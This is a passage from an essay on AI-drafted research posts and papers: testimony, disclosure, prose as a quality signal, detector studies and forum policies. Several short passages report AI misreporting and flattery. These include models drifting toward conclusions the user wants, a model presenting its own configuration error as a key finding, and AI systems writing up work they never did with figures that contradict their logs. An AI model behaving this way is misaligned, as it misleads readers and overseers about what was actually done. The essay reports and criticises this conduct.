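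The argument doesn't have to assume that models lack minds. The first comment displayed under the essay points out that even if they have minds, their text is "not your testimony". If you published a brilliant colleague's post as your own, readers would be wrong about whose judgement they were relying on, however good that judgement was. The moderator who recommended the essay also doubted its stronger claims about missing mental elements, but thought most of its reasons would still apply if LLM-generated text became better and more truthful.

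This premise supports only the narrower conclusion that people shouldn't pass off a model's text as their own. It doesn't show that readers of such text are "interact[ing] with nothing", as TsviBT puts it, and that claim becomes less true as models improve. A capable model's analysis, labelled as such, may be more useful than the user's own opinion.

Philosophers have usually given other reasons for denying that machines can testify. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) finds three in the literature: machines have no intentions, nobody can hold them responsible, and they can't betray anyone's trust. More capable models might cast doubt on the claim about intentions, but capability alone doesn't make it possible to hold a model responsible, and for now people blame the company or the user. People can still learn from machines. The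 philosopher Elizabeth Fricker calls recorded station announcements "fake testimony" but accepts that passengers can learn train times from them.

Readers could in principle question a model too. One LessWrong user suggested that the site host a lasting agent for each model, with its own record, to endorse or disown the posts that the model helped write. Now, a reader who asks about an AI-drafted post usually reaches the person who posted it. If that person pastes the question into a new chat, the model that answers has read the post but has to guess why the earlier conversation led to the post's conclusion.

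### Endorsing a text after a model has written it

Suppose an author reads a model's draft closely, agrees with every sentence and could defend each one. On the assurance view, publishing the draft makes it the author's testimony. Witnesses often sign statements that a police officer typed up, and those statements are theirs because they knowingly take responsibility for them, whoever chose the words.

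On the evidence view, the test is whether the author would have noticed an error. TsviBT came close to this in a reply, where he accepted that his objection is weaker if the author would have corrected the text on any of a hundred points and changed nothing only because it was all correct. Whether the author would notice errors is a better test than how much they edited, since someone can reword every paragraph without checking a single claim. Authors could test themselves by having a colleague plant ten errors in a draft and counting how many they catch.

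Agreeing with each sentence isn't quite enough. For TsviBT, someone who asserts a statement also conveys that it is relevant and roughly representative of what they think. One LessWrong moderator cares most about the implied promise that each statement is interesting enough to belong in the discussion.

Statements about the author's own mind need particular care, because endorsing "I was surprised" afterwards can't make it true. Willison won't let a model write that his code "is designed to help make code easier to maintain", because the model has made up the reason. He may want his code to be easy to maintain, so he could overlook such a sentence. Neel Nanda, the interpretability researcher who dictates his drafts, told LessWrong's moderators that he cuts anything the model adds that he considers false testimony. He proposed that authors declare that they stand by a text as much as if they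 had written it. A moderator agreed that this was roughly the right standard, but had been surprised by how badly people, including established users, judge whether they meet it.

Another LessWrong user was dictating a long series of posts and having Claude clean up the transcripts. Two-thirds of the way through, he hadn't noticed any unintended additions or omissions. But when he reread the results, he found them "basically useless" and ended up replacing practically every sentence. He mostly blamed his dictation, which had left out too much. He had believed what the drafts said, but he already understood the ideas, so he hadn't noticed that almost nobody else would follow them.

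An author who carefully endorses a model's text can therefore turn it into testimony about its subject, and readers can question and blame that author. But the endorsement can't show them how the author would have reasoned unaided. Readers also can't see how careful the endorsement was, so an author might do better to write, "Claude suggested this argument, and I have checked every step except the last." That credits Claude, and readers know which step to examine.

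### Ghostwriters

One commenter thought it bad manners to pass off AI text as your own, and wrote that nearly the same would apply to hiring a ghostwriter to expand a rough draft. The commenter added that ghostwriting had never become a problem because ghostwriters cost so much more. The comparison supports the narrower version of TsviBT's argument without any theory of machine minds, since ghostwriters have minds.

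People accept ghostwriting in some settings. If a politician reads out a speechwriter's promise to cut taxes, voters can hold the politician to it, but the speech's elegant structure is poor evidence of how the politician thinks. Much the same is true of a carefully endorsed AI-drafted post, which works as a guarantee but is a poor sample of the endorser's reasoning.

Whether an author's guarantee is enough depends on what readers need. If an established researcher reports a result, readers may need little more than the result and someone to answer for it. A newcomer's guarantee is worth less because they have no reputation to lose, so readers have to rely more on the reasoning in the post. When a ghostwriter charged thousands of dollars, somebody had to think the idea was worth the money, but a model will write up an idea for a few cents whether or not anyone has thought about it.

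Audiences also know that politicians use speechwriters, so the practice deceives hardly anyone. If forum readers came to expect AI drafting too, an unlabelled post would mislead fewer of them, but they would learn less from the author's name.

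## Preprints and cover letters: clear prose as a sign of clear thought

Readers who know nothing about an author often decide from the first few paragraphs whether a post is worth their time. Mills argues that clear prose was a reasonable guide when muddled authors produced muddled text, but a model can make a muddled idea read clearly. Mills also writes that if an author asks for citations when no good ones exist, Claude will link to poor ones as though they were authoritative. The finished post then has the sources and caveats that readers take for care, but no considered thought behind them. Mills gives up on a text much faster for sounding like AI than for typos or broken English.

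Clear prose never showed that an idea was true. At most it showed that the author had worked the idea out.

### How much readers can infer from clarity

Suppose, for illustration, that 200 of 600 posts have a worked-out idea behind them. Without AI, 80% of those 200 read clearly, and so do 20% of the other 400. That makes 160 clear posts with a worked-out idea and 80 without, so a clear post has a 67% chance of having one. The likelihood ratio, 80% to 20%, is four.

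Now suppose that with AI these figures rise to 95% and 90%. The effect on readers depends on who uses it:

| Who uses AI | Clear posts with a worked-out idea | Clear posts without one | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a clear post has a worked-out idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 160 | 80 | 4.00 | 67% |
| Half of each group | 175 | 220 | 1.59 | 44% |
| Everyone | 190 | 360 | 1.06 | 35% |
| Only authors without a worked-out idea | 160 | 360 | 0.89 | 31% |

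If everyone uses AI, readers learn almost nothing from clarity, because about a third of clear posts have a worked-out idea, roughly the same share as among all posts. If only the muddled authors use it, a clear post is slightly less likely than average to have a worked-out idea, while half of the 80 unclear posts have one. That case is extreme, but muddled authors do have more to gain from AI, which in this example raises their chance of writing clearly by 70 percentage points and everyone else's by 15.

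When half of each group uses AI, authors who write their own posts lose credibility too. Their clear posts still have a worked-out idea 67% of the time, compared with 35% for clear AI-drafted posts, but readers who can't tell them apart have to give both a 44% chance. Readers who can tell should give an AI-drafted post about a one-in-three chance, the same as before they saw how clearly it was written. Knowing that AI drafted the post removes a reason to trust the author without giving readers a reason to think the idea is bad. Mills goes further and says readers will assume that there probably isn't a good idea underneath. That would be justified only if muddled authors use AI more than others do, or leave more of the work to it.

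### How common AI-generated research text is

Estimates of how many papers are written with AI help vary widely depending on what researchers count. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, searched nearly 1.2 million biomedical papers for words that models overuse. They projected how often each word would have appeared if the trends from before ChatGPT had continued. The word "these", for example, was projected to appear in 33% of abstracts in December 2025 but appeared in 50%. From many such words, they estimated that 89% of that month's papers showed signs of AI help. They assumed that people hadn't picked up the models' vocabulary themselves, and their estimate includes papers in which a model polished just one paragraph.

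Nanyang Technological University's *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026) reports a much lower figure from a stricter count. Richard She ran the detector Pangram on thousands of biomedical articles and found at least one AI-written passage in 12.4% of those from 2025.

The best figures for 2026 come from mathematics. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) sampled papers from arXiv, a site for preprints, which are papers that have usually not yet been peer reviewed. In August 2026, their detector classified 23.1% of prose passages and 17.6% of proofs in mathematics papers as AI-generated. Before 2023, the share was essentially zero. They set the detector strictly enough that it wrongly flagged fewer than one in 10,000 passages from before ChatGPT.

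Huang and colleagues also trained a version of their detector to separate AI-generated text from human text that a model had polished. In recent arXiv papers, it classified up to 31.1% of a month's passages as generated, but never more than 1.1% as polished. This surprised them, and they concluded that researchers commonly go beyond polishing. However, the detector's training examples of polished text were passages that a model had rewritten once, following a single instruction, so it may not recognise text polished over many rounds of editing.

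Authors rarely tell readers that they used AI. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) reports that researchers at Peking University examined more than 75,000 papers and found only 76 that disclosed using AI writing tools. Academic readers therefore often face a mix of papers, some written with AI, without knowing which. This may be different for forum posts.

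### What happened to the link between prose and quality

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, Science, 2025) studied 2.1 million preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social sciences). It dated each author's adoption of AI to the first abstract its detector flagged, then compared the author's output with that of similar authors who had no flagged abstracts. After adoption, output was 36.2% higher on arXiv, 52.9% higher on bioRxiv and 59.8% higher on SSRN.

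The increase was larger for authors who probably weren't native English speakers. The team guessed this from names and institutions. On bioRxiv, the increase was 89.3% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions and 40.0% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. On arXiv, the increases were 37.7% and 23.7%.

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that the method used to date AI adoption can by itself produce an apparent rise in output. An author who posts three papers in a month is more likely to have one flagged than an author who posts one, so the month of adoption tends to be a busy one. The month before contains no flagged paper, so it tends to be quiet, and later output looks high by comparison even if AI has no effect. When they flagged abstracts containing "data", "paper"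 or "find" instead of signs of AI, they got almost the same rise.

*A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, the reply by Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), uses methods that avoid this problem. Authors whose work the detector had flagged in 2023 produced 17% to 25% more in early 2024 than in early 2022, depending on how strict the detector was. A comparison that included authors who hadn't yet adopted AI found an increase of about 7%, which the team considers a lower bound. The rise is probably real but smaller than the team first reported, and they don't claim that AI caused it.

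The dispute doesn't affect their finding about prose. The team measured the complexity of the writing with a formula based on sentence and word length. As a rough measure of quality, they checked whether each preprint had been published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to have been published this way if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR followed the same pattern.

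This suggests that readers could once take complex prose as a sign of quality, but that it stopped being one when models could produce it. It isn't a direct test of Mills's argument, because complex prose isn't the same as clear prose and may well be less clear. A more mundane explanation is that models tend to write long words and sentences, so the complexity of an AI-assisted paper may partly reflect how much its author left to the model. Authors who left it nearly everything may have been careless about the research too. Reviewers may also have recognised the style and disliked it.

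Editors at the management journal Organization Science can still use the writing to sort papers. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), who help to edit the journal, analysed 6,957 submissions. Since ChatGPT appeared, submissions had risen by 42% and become considerably harder to read, and heavily AI-generated papers accounted for nearly all of both changes. *More Versus Better, Part III* reports that the editors reject the great majority of AI-written papers without sending them to reviewers.

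At machine-learning conferences, the warning seems to apply only to submissions with the most AI-like abstracts. *MELD* (2026), which presents another detector, ranked submissions by how AI-like their abstracts were. The most AI-like tenth had a lower acceptance rate, but rates were about the same across the other nine tenths. If models learn to write better, even the worst papers may stop standing out.

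### How AI changed job applications

Mills's argument is hard to test on research papers, because the people who judge a paper's quality have also read its prose. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses a more independent measure of quality in its study of about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Applicants there send a price and a short written proposal, and the site later records whether the person hired finished the job and how the employer rated it.

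They had a language model score 1.6 million proposals, mainly on whether the applicant had read the advertisement and responded to its details. Before ChatGPT, applicants who spent longer on an application wrote better-tailored proposals, and a better-tailored proposal predicted that the applicant would complete the job with a five-star rating. Employers seem to have known this, since for jobs with a budget of $30 to $250, a proposal scoring one standard deviation higher helped an applicant as much as cutting the price by $25.67.

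By the spring of 2024, that advantage had fallen to $14.85, and better proposals no longer predicted success. The site had introduced its own AI writing tool, and proposals written with it scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. Among people who used the tool, those who spent longer on an application got lower scores. Time spent still predicted success on the job almost as well as before, but employers could no longer recognise careful applicants from their proposals.

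Galdin and Silbert then simulated the market as it was before ChatGPT, but without written proposals. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Other information didn't make up for the loss, because everything else employers could see about a worker, including reputation on the site, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. The simulation shows what happens if proposals lose all their value, but employers in 2024 still paid more for workers with good ones, perhaps out of habit.

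A research post gives readers far more to evaluate than a proposal that took two minutes to write. They can look for contradictions, follow the steps of the argument and notice when the author avoids an obvious objection. But they have to read closely to do this, and the first impression was supposed to help them decide whether a post was worth reading closely.

### Whether prose was ever a fair test

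Defenders of AI drafting can reply that this is no great loss, because readers should judge the ideas and ignore the prose. Many good researchers write badly, and some confused ones write well. Relying on prose also favours native English speakers. In the comments on Mills's essay, a scientist who writes English as a second language called language models a staggering improvement in the lives of people like him. He said they used to have to beg a native-speaking colleague to correct their papers, and broken English made them sound unintelligent. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that in 2025 authors used AI in 72% of papers from countries where most people aren't native English speakers, and in 37% of papers from countries where most are.

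The complaint about fairness is correct, even if prose is a strong signal. Suppose that among second-language authors, 40% of posts with a worked-out idea read clearly, as do 10% of posts without one. The likelihood ratio is still four, and a clear post still has a 67% chance of having a worked-out idea. But a reader who skips unclear posts misses 60% of these authors' worked-out ideas, compared with 20% in the original example.

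However, a writer can show understanding in imperfect English. Galdin and Silbert found that employers valued evidence that the applicant had understood the job. They also scored proposals on grammar, tone and relevant skills, but found no clear sign that employers would pay more for these.

Losing the signal may not help outsiders much either. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may rely more on an author's reputation and institution when they can't rely on the writing. At Organization Science, newcomers and teams from non-English-speaking institutions were the most likely to use AI, but using it didn't improve their chances in review and may have harmed them. The scientist who welcomed language models also noted that nearly all non-native applicants for PhD positions now write in the same AI officialese. Nobody holds it against them, but the style conveys nothing, and a well-written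 letter in a human style stands out.

Authors can get help with English without having an AI develop the whole argument. Huang and colleagues wrote some passages of their paper in Chinese, had Claude translate them, and then revised the English. Readers can still learn something about the authors' thinking from the order and emphasis of the argument, if the translation preserves them.

### What it takes to check a post

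Judging ideas directly is better than judging prose, but it takes much longer, so readers used prose to decide which ideas to judge. Suppose checking whether a post has a worked-out idea takes two hours. In the first example, if nobody uses AI, a reader who checks only clear posts spends three hours for each worked-out idea they find. If everyone uses AI, the reader spends almost six hours, which is hardly better than choosing posts at random.

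For *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?* (2026), Contaldi, a physicist at Imperial College London, had an AI agent analyse arXiv's submission records and write the first draft. This took less than four hours from the first question, and Contaldi estimates that it would normally have taken at least a week. He argues that output outside computer science jumped in early 2026 because AI agents had become able to complete research.

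To check this, a reader would have to confirm that the counts match arXiv's records, then refit the trend and see whether the jump remains under other reasonable choices. An agent could help with both. It is harder to decide whether something else could have changed in mathematics at the same time. Contaldi knows of no candidate, but a sceptical reader has to look for one, which requires knowing the field.

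References need checking as well. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the rate was one in 2,828 in 2023. Fabrication is still rare, and a reader can check in a minute whether a paper exists, but checking whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it takes much longer.

Checking is most practical when the post contains something verifiable, such as code to run or a proof that software can check. Even then, the reader must make sure the software checked the theorem the post describes. Checking is also worthwhile for anyone about to build on a result, since a day of checking could save months. On a forum, one expert who checks a post and explains the problem in a comment saves everyone else from repeating the work, though somebody still has to choose which posts to check first.

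Forecasts and arguments about strategy, which are common in alignment research, are the hardest posts to check. The main flaw may be something the author never considered, and a reader has to redo much of the thinking to find it. Evidence of the author's care would be most useful for these posts.

Readers also have more papers to check. arXiv received a record 40,363 submissions in September 2026, and in October it began limiting each submitter to two new papers a month. Contaldi doubts that this will reduce the total much. Mathematics submissions roughly doubled in a year, and about two-thirds of that growth came from an increase in authors rather than in papers per author. Single-author mathematics papers rose by 70%, compared with 33% for papers with several authors. A co-author is often the first person to check an argument, so more of that work may now fall to readers.

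AI can do some of the reviewing. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers could verify claims and flag inconsistent methods. But Gartenberg and colleagues found that AI-generated reviews at their journal covered a narrower range of topics than human reviews, with more on theory and less on data. A reader could ask a model specifically about the data, but would first have to realise that the data needed attention.

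Mills accepts that an AI-drafted post may contain careful thinking but doesn't consider it worth looking for. Skipping these posts is sensible for someone with an hour to read and hundreds of posts to choose from. But if everyone in the example used AI, that reader would miss all 200 worked-out ideas.

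## Stafiniak's co-written defence: AI drafting to free effort for ideas

Stafiniak and Claude reply to Mills that readers who close a post because it sounds like AI will reject more and more good work along with the bad. Their *In Defense of Writing With an LLM* is a better guide to AI drafting than most defences, because they describe how they work and admit several things that weaken their case.

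### How Stafiniak and Claude write an article

Stafiniak has a full-time job and has read and argued about the philosophy of mind for years. He brings a half-formed idea to Claude, and they discuss it for several hours, sometimes over more than one session, and produce an article. In March 2026 they were publishing about one a day, a pace they said was probably unsustainable. Every article carries Claude's name, and they expect to lose readers because of it.

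They compare the process at its best to writing poetry, which Stafiniak did seriously for many years. Claude surveys a subject, Stafiniak senses that something is missing and types a phrase or a paragraph pointing towards it, and Claude writes a new survey that includes it. For most of the articles, they add, Stafiniak simply reads some philosophy, thinks about it, tells Claude what to write about and edits the result.

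The essay's postscript contains a small example of the errors Stafiniak has to catch. Claude wrote that a friend had read a draft and asked who takes responsibility for the sentences. Stafiniak left this in but added in brackets that Claude had jumped to conclusions, because the friend hadn't seen the article. He could correct this at once because he knew what his friend had read, but a similar mistake about a philosopher he had last read six months earlier would have been much easier to miss.

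### AI-written or unwritten

Mills asks why authors whose thinking is clear don't write the text themselves. Stafiniak and Claude answer that many people would then not write the text at all. Someone with a job and a family can spend an afternoon stuck on a blank page, a half-remembered passage or one difficult sentence. Stafiniak had been doing the thinking for years, but without Claude it would have stayed in notebooks and conversation logs.

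If that is true of a particular post, the author claim hardly applies to it. An author who was never going to write the draft doesn't lose understanding by having AI write it, and may well learn something from several hours of discussion.

But it isn't obviously true of someone who publishes every day. If each article takes three hours of conversation, seven take 21 hours a week, and most people could write at least one essay by hand in that time. The author is then choosing between seven AI-drafted articles and one or two hand-written ones. They could also post rough notes, which the alignment forums accept. The argument fits someone with one free evening a month much better.

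### What Stafiniak and Claude concede

They write that an article is not a faithful record of what Stafiniak thinks. Some of the arguments, examples and citations come from Claude, and he keeps them because they make an interesting picture, even where he would have written something else. They call this closer to curation than to authorship. They defend it by saying that most of the articles are conjectures, published to find their flaws, and that neither of them would necessarily stake a reputation on a given argument. This is a reasonable way to explore philosophy if readers know about it, but it would be a bad way to write a research post about whether a safety technique works, since readers would assume that the author kept each argument because it seemed sound.

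Stafiniak and Claude's second concession is more worrying. They think Mills's complaint about clear prose hiding vague ideas was right in 2023, but that the main problem now is that models supply consistent claims, supporting arguments and citations that together drift towards what the user would like to be true. Even people who thought carefully before typing anything can get back a version of their own thesis, improved in ways they find gratifying. Stafiniak and Claude say they take account of this but don't claim to have solved it.

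Their method seems poorly suited to solving it. Stafiniak selects for interest, novelty and coherence, and a flattering picture is likely to seem interesting and coherent to the person it flatters. Their advice to readers has the same problem. They ask readers to ignore the style and judge whether a theory explains the facts, engages with the literature, makes predictions and avoids contradicting itself. Only the tests on facts and predictions compare the theory with the world. If models are as good at building coherent pictures as the essay claims, AI-drafted articles will often pass the other two tests whether or not the theory is any good.

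Finally, Stafiniak and Claude concede that prose normally shows an author's attitude to a claim, because it "leans in or pulls back". Readers use this to work out which ideas matter most to the author and which are speculative. In a co-written article they can't tell whose emphasis they are reading, and knowing that Claude helped doesn't restore that information. Stafiniak and Claude accept that this is a real drawback, which concedes most of the reader claim.

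They propose to tell readers which theses they would defend under pressure and which they are only trying out. They begin to do this in the essay, expressing considerable confidence that there is more to having a mind than having conscious experience, and much less confidence that current models lack knowledge. A few sentences like these help a lot with the main theses, but little with the dozens of smaller claims in an article. A careful writer would have decided whether to hedge each of those while writing.

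### Whether the thinking comes first

The essay ends by advising people to do the thinking but to recognise that writing the sentences is a separate activity. Stafiniak's own articles are a poor example of this. If he had finished thinking before Claude began to write, Claude would have had no arguments to contribute and no room to improve his thesis in a flattering direction. The comparison with poetry also undermines the advice, because he and Claude describe a poem's words as a probe into something the poet can't know any other way. That is very close to saying that writing is thinking, except that Claude now writes most of the words. Stafiniak and Claude are sharing the thinking, which may produce good philosophy but doesn't show that thinking and writing are separate.

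Clara Collier, who edits the magazine Asterisk, gives an example of why drafting is hard to separate from thinking. In a podcast conversation quoted in *Why you should almost never use AI to write anything*, she describes turning an outline into prose, struggling with a transition, and then realising that it won't work because the two points don't belong together. She adds that a model given the same outline won't check whether the outline is bad. An author can ask it to, but Collier wasn't looking for a fault in hers. She found it because she couldn't write a sentence, and a fluent model can write a smooth transition between almost any two points.

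The programmer Fernando Borretti, a harsher critic, thinks the distinction between ideas and writing is a convenient excuse. In *Human Routers of Machine Words*, Borretti (2026) calls it unfalsifiable, because an author whose AI-drafted post is bad can always say that the ideas were good and only the writing was bad. He argues that only the writing is observable. That is nearly right about a stranger's forum post, where most readers have only the text, but wrong about authors in general, since a colleague can question them, run their code or check their predictions.

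Borretti also argues that ideas in the head are more like dreams than logical sentences, and that writing makes them precise. If so, nobody can delegate the writing without also delegating the idea. That seems plausible for a new argument about AI strategy, but much less so for a finished experiment, where the researcher has already put most of the idea into code, measurements and a graph.

### Talent, tools and choices

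*In Defense of AI Writing* (Entis, 2026), from the AI newsletter company Every, gives a simpler reason to separate ideas from writing, which is that having something compelling to say and writing well don't always go together. It defends the consultant Mike Taylor, who used an AI ghostwriter for one of his most popular Every articles and for most of the posts on his own blog. Taylor revises sections and changes the structure but doesn't write most of the text.

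Both claims are true, but they are about talent. People don't have to write well to find a gap in an argument, and Galbraith's experiments suggest that they can learn a lot by writing a clumsy draft.

Tim O'Reilly (2026), the founder of the technical publisher O'Reilly Media, makes a more ambitious case in *Writing with AI*. He calls AI a medium, like paint or photography, whose masters haven't appeared yet. He is answering the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who argues that art results from making many choices and that someone who types a hundred-word prompt has made only about a hundred. O'Reilly replies that a photographer also makes far fewer choices than a painter, and that a lifetime of reading and thinking may lie behind a short prompt.

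A lifetime of experience may lie behind the prompt, but the model receives only the hundred words. Someone with twenty years in the field and someone with twenty minutes could type the same prompt and get equally good posts back. This may not matter for a work of art, but readers of a research post are partly trying to find out which of the two wrote it.

O'Reilly is more cautious in practice than in theory. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, who values writing mostly for the process, compares using AI to having a robot run a marathon for you. O'Reilly instead compares it to an electric bicycle that helps only while the rider pedals, though he admits that AI also has a mode that needs no pedalling. Licon (2026), in *AI writing ≠ AI outsourcing*, makes much the same distinction between writing with AI and outsourcing to it. He complains, rightly, that AI-text detectors can't tell the two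 apart, but readers can't either.

### Authors working in a second language

The best case for AI help with sentences comes from people who have to publish in a language they didn't grow up with. The scientist who praised language models in the comments on Mills's essay said that journals won't accept broken English, that many researchers can't afford a professional editor, and that with a model they can write almost as fast as in their native language. Hanania (2026), in *Let Bad Writers Use AI to Compose Text*, would let anyone who writes badly use AI this way, as long as they disclose it. He says he writes too quickly and too well to gain much from it himself.

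For these authors, thinking and writing English sentences are partly separate. A physicist who works out an argument in Portuguese faces its gaps and awkward transitions before any English is written. But this supports using AI for translation and correction more than for drafting. If the physicist gives the model six bullet points in Portuguese and asks for an English essay, the model fills the gaps in the argument as well as writing the English.

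Second-language authors may also find the result harder to check. Another commenter on Mills's essay thought native speakers had a growing advantage because they could correct a model until it sounded human, while everyone else would "stumble in the dark". A less fluent reader is likely to miss the difference between "suggests" and "shows", or between "may" and "might well". One remedy is to have a different model translate the English back and compare it with the original. A third commenter, also not a native speaker, used Claude so little that he could easily declare its part. He had it check his grammar and added a footnote to the one phrase it supplied.

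### Experts with too much to say

Stafiniak and Claude also argue that AI drafting helps people who know their subject well. The more thoroughly someone has thought about a subject, they say, the harder it is to put the connected ideas in an order that a newcomer can follow, and Claude is good at finding such an order. They defend some habits that readers dislike in AI prose, such as announcing what comes next and explaining why a point matters, as good practice for dense material.

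They credit this point to a commenter on Mills's essay, but the commenter had put it as a question. The longer the commenter had thought about a favourite subject, the messier their thoughts on it came out, and they wondered whether this meant they didn't really understand it. Mills answered that a muddled idea always produces a muddled text, but a clear idea can too, because writing is hard. Another commenter suspected that the first knew many details but didn't understand how they fit together.

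Experts can't easily tell whether they understand a subject or only know its details, and putting the ideas in order is one way to find out. If a model orders the ideas instead, experts who understand the subject still get a useful explanation, but those who only know the details get one that looks just as good, so they don't find out. Explaining the subject aloud to a newcomer before asking for a draft would usually show them which is true.

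### Time saved and time spent checking

Whether AI drafting frees any effort depends first on how long the author needs to check the draft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher would take eight hours to write a post by hand and one hour to get a draft from a model. The draft makes 40 factual claims, and an unfamiliar claim takes ten minutes to check. If she gave the model a detailed outline and it added only five claims of its own, checking those takes 50 minutes and she saves about six hours. If she gave it a one-line prompt and has to check all 40, checking takes almost seven hours, and she saves only about 20 minutes unless she skips some of the checks. The saving is therefore largest for authors who have already done most of the thinking.

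O'Reilly began his own essay with a 300-word prompt, which Claude turned into a 660-word draft. The final essay had 3,000 words, of which Claude had supplied perhaps 40 or 50. He thinks he spent "considerably more time" than if he had dashed off his thoughts unaided. The extra time went into ideas. Claude suggested that he address Chiang's argument, which he had read and forgotten, and found early reactions to photography by the painter Paul Delaroche and the poet Charles Baudelaire. But O'Reilly wrote more than 98% of the published words himself, so his essay is evidence for using a model as a research assistant.

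Even that has a drawback, according to the education writer Stephen Downes. In a post also called *Writing with AI*, Downes (2026) points out that O'Reilly had never heard of Delaroche until Claude quoted him. Downes cites people because he has read them and seen the connection himself, and he writes that we don't know what O'Reilly meant by the quotation. This criticism is a little unfair, since O'Reilly looked up the sources and warned that Delaroche probably never said the line he is best known for. But readers can no longer assume as confidently as they once did that an unexpected reference means the author has read widely.

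### More ideas or more posts

Stafiniak used the time saved by AI drafting to produce a new article nearly every day. In *Using AI Instead Of Writing Turns Your Brain Into Cheez Whiz*, Johnstone (2026) quotes the blogger Aella, who plans to use AI as soon as it can match her voice because she could then "say so much more". Johnstone is appalled, but Aella's reason is coherent, because if she already knows what she thinks about 50 subjects, more posts mean more of her ideas in print.

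This differs from what researchers usually mean by freeing effort for ideas, which is spending the saved hours on a better experiment or a harder look at the argument. The evidence that this happens is thin. Scientists whose papers show signs of AI do seem to publish more, but that doesn't show that they thought longer about each paper. The Middlebury students who had AI do the work read less and stopped sooner, though they had little reason to care about the subject, and a researcher who does care might behave differently. The simplest test would be to have researchers log their hours for a few months with and without AI drafting, to see whether the time moved to experiments, reading or the next post.

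Some of the work that authors hand over to AI may also be more valuable than it feels. An editor at The American Conservative, in *Using AI-Generated Prose Hurts Your Career and the Whole Industry*, finds that contributors mostly use AI for the dull background an article has to include. The editor calls this "donkey work" and thinks that doing it helps writers understand their subject and sometimes changes their minds. That is convincing for a writer new to a subject, but a researcher who has explained the same standard method in ten earlier posts probably learns very little from explaining it again.

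### How well models pick out the key finding

An author who lets an AI write the sentences of a research post also tends to let it make some decisions about what matters, such as which result goes first. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested how well current models make such decisions. In October 2026, the group gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other's work.

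The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that a task with a score of 65% is still a failed task, because a person has to find and fix each mistake. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do. A polished write-up of that result would have been worse than none, because its main claim would have been false.

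Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a second round from November in which, again, none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. On research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a model's assurance that its draft stresses the right things may mean little.

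These are one organisation's tasks and standards, and a researcher can avoid much of the problem by telling the model the main finding. The weakness may also be temporary. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points in a month, and Epoch AI had already dropped one chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. For now, though, choosing the key finding is a poor task to delegate, and it is one of the decisions an author makes while drafting.

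### Which kinds of post suit AI drafting

One commenter on Mills's essay distinguishes texts by the purpose of their wording. He lets Claude write technical specifications because he cares about the decisions in them, not their exact wording. The defence is strongest for texts like these, because the author has already made the decisions and mistakes usually show up when somebody tries to build what is specified. O'Reilly's interview summaries are similar. He says he wouldn't have time to write them without AI, and he can check them against a transcript.

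The same commenter would let Claude write research papers too, since they only convey results. Another replied that this might work for papers of the form "I ran experiment X and found Y", but that Claude overclaims and overinterprets so often that he frequently wishes he had written the text himself. Each is probably right about a different part of the paper. A model can describe the equipment, sample and measurements from the author's records, and the author can check every number, but the author needs to write the sentence about what the result means.

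Reports are much riskier if the model also did the research. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had nine AI systems each work on 15 open scientific problems and write up the results, the Russian business site Inc. reports. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed a scientific integrity check, mostly because the systems described work they hadn't done. Some also gave figures that contradicted their own logs. GPT-6 Astra had the best record, with 11 of its 15 papers passing, but it also judged the papers. An author who didn't run the experiment has to compare such a report with the logs line by line, which uses up much of the time the model saved.

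The defence is weaker for arguments. Readers can check the steps, but the author is most likely to know which step is doubtful, and often finds out by trying to write it. The strength of the defence also depends on the author's experience. The security expert Bruce Schneier, whom Willison quotes, calls the policy memos he sets his students "gym tasks", because they are useful only as exercise for the students. A "work task" is one where somebody needs the result. An established researcher's fifth post defending the same position may be purely a work task. A newcomer's first post on an alignment forum is usually both, and if a model drafts it, the newcomer misses the exercise.

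AI drafting is least suited to statements of the author's beliefs, such as "this result changed my mind", because a model's version would only be a guess. These statements are also short, so an author who knows what they believe can type them in a few seconds and would save almost no time by using a model. If the author doesn't know yet, they need to stop and think about it, however the rest of the post gets written.

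## LessWrong's rule and the EA Forum's labels

If readers can no longer judge an unfamiliar author's thinking from the prose, a forum can at least tell them whether a person or a model wrote it. LessWrong and the EA Forum both set out to do this in spring 2026. LessWrong has authors mark the parts a model wrote. The EA Forum also relied on its authors at first, but switched to software after two months.

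### One minute per 50 words

LessWrong's first rules date from 2025, when *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* barred newcomers from using any AI text in a first submission. Established users could use a model's help if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the result. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least one minute per 50 words, leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant.

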